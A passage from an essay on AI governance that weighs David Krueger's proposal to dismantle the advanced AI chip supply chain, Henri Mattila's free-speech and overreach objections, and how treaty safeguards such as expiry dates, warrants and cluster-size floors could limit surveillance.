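In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, but not phones or laptops. He thinks that merely slowing AI development would not be enough, according to *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). Under his proposal, governments would buy out the companies and pay people to hand in stray chips, and countries would check that the others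 had done the same.

Krueger offers this as a way to avoid choosing between "let it rip", where anyone may use AI as they like, and "lock it down", where the government watches what people do on their computers. He accepts that governments might have to monitor people who had worked in the chip industry, but says this "wouldn't require anything approaching mass surveillance".

His plan applies the logic of the 1946 consultants to chips. Nobody would be allowed to have a large cluster, so inspectors would not have to work out what one was computing. Scher and colleagues considered this option and agree that a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They still prefer to monitor the chips, so that people can go on using existing AI.

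Losing most of that use would be the main drawback of Krueger's plan. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the loss was worth accepting if necessary, though there might be ways to give up less. Researchers could also keep improving algorithms on the remaining computers. Krueger acknowledges that the plan becomes less effective with time, as chips spread and freely available models improve.

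Henri Mattila, who describes himself as a skeptic of both doomsday scenarios and political overreach, interviewed Krueger twice in 2026. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he objects that such controls would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business, violating the spirit and perhaps the letter of the First Amendment. He expects heavy regulation to slow innovation and concentrate power in the firms with the best political connections. He supports strict controls on nuclear weapons, but says nobody has shown him how smarter software would lead to extinction. When basic freedoms are at stake, he puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict them.

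The free-speech objection is stronger against MIRI's research ban than against Krueger's plan. A ban on publishing restricts speech directly, while closing a chip factory mostly raises questions about property, which a buyout partly answers. Mattila's worry about favored firms also applies more to a licensing system than to a plan that closes the whole industry. His point about the burden of proof is harder to answer, because even a well-designed inspection system can't show that the danger is real.

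Mattila asked whether governments could instead require a human to stay in charge of important decisions. Krueger answered that enforcing this would take "unprecedented levels of surveillance", because anyone can run AI software on a personal computer. If he is right, such a rule could intrude on far more people than closing factories would, even though it sounds much milder.

### Stopping before the searches spread

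A time-limited agreement could end before inspectors had to look for small computers. In the illustration, if the computing needed for a dangerous training run fell fourfold a year, a five-year limit on large runs would expire at about the time a dangerous run could fit on 16 chips. If research restrictions slowed the fall to 1.5-fold a year, the agreement could last about 15 years.

Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not leave enough time to learn how to control a superintelligence. Governments would also face a harder decision at the end of the halt than at the beginning, since dangerous training would have become much cheaper. They might extend the agreement and start searching small sites after all, but they would have to choose that openly, and a government that objected could refuse.

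### Which treaty safeguards would still hold

Nuclear and missile inspectors kept to narrow mandates partly because the mandates described physical things, such as nuclear material or the length of a missile stage. Research has no such clear boundary. MIRI's draft includes a procedure for changing the definition of restricted research, and Scher and colleagues want to be able to add other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI. A fixed list would soon be out of date, so some flexibility is unavoidable. But a treaty could require each member to consent to any major extension, as states did with the Additional Protocol. That would be slower, and states that refused might become havens for the newly banned work.

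An expiry date would work as well for a wide system as for a narrow one, because the treaty would end unless governments renewed it. MIRI's draft is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and member governments would have to decide when that is. The agencies and criminal offenses that governments created to enforce the treaty could outlast it, so the national laws behind them would need their own expiry dates.

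Judicial warrants could still protect homes and personal computers in countries with independent courts. For international searches, Scher suggests approval by an international judge whom the host country has accepted. But judges would often have little evidence to consider, because forbidden research may consist of a few people writing code, with nothing like the deliveries or waste that can raise suspicion about a chemical plant. Warrants also offer little protection against monitoring that needs no particular suspicion, such as software that reads all of a company's code. Employees might have to accept such monitoring to keep their jobs.

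Reciprocity would still restrain the United States and China, because both have many AI researchers and would want their own people treated decently. It would not protect a country such as France, which would have to admit American and Chinese auditors without sending any in return. It would also do little for researchers whose own government wants to watch them. If the United States and China both found it useful to monitor their own scientists closely, neither would have much reason to restrain the other.

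A fixed lower limit would protect ordinary people more directly. The treaty could turn MIRI's objection to monitoring consumer computers into a rule, perhaps by forbidding inspectors to search for clusters of fewer than eight chips. Peter Barnett, by contrast, says that if scattered training became practical, he would consider lowering the size of cluster that owners may keep unmonitored, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A fixed limit would rule out the first measure, and the treaty could also forbid the second. But the ban would stop working once a dangerous run fitted under the limit, which in the illustration happens after about five years at the fourfold rate and almost 18 at the slower one. Advocates who want to reassure critics would have to commit in advance to letting the ban lapse at that point.
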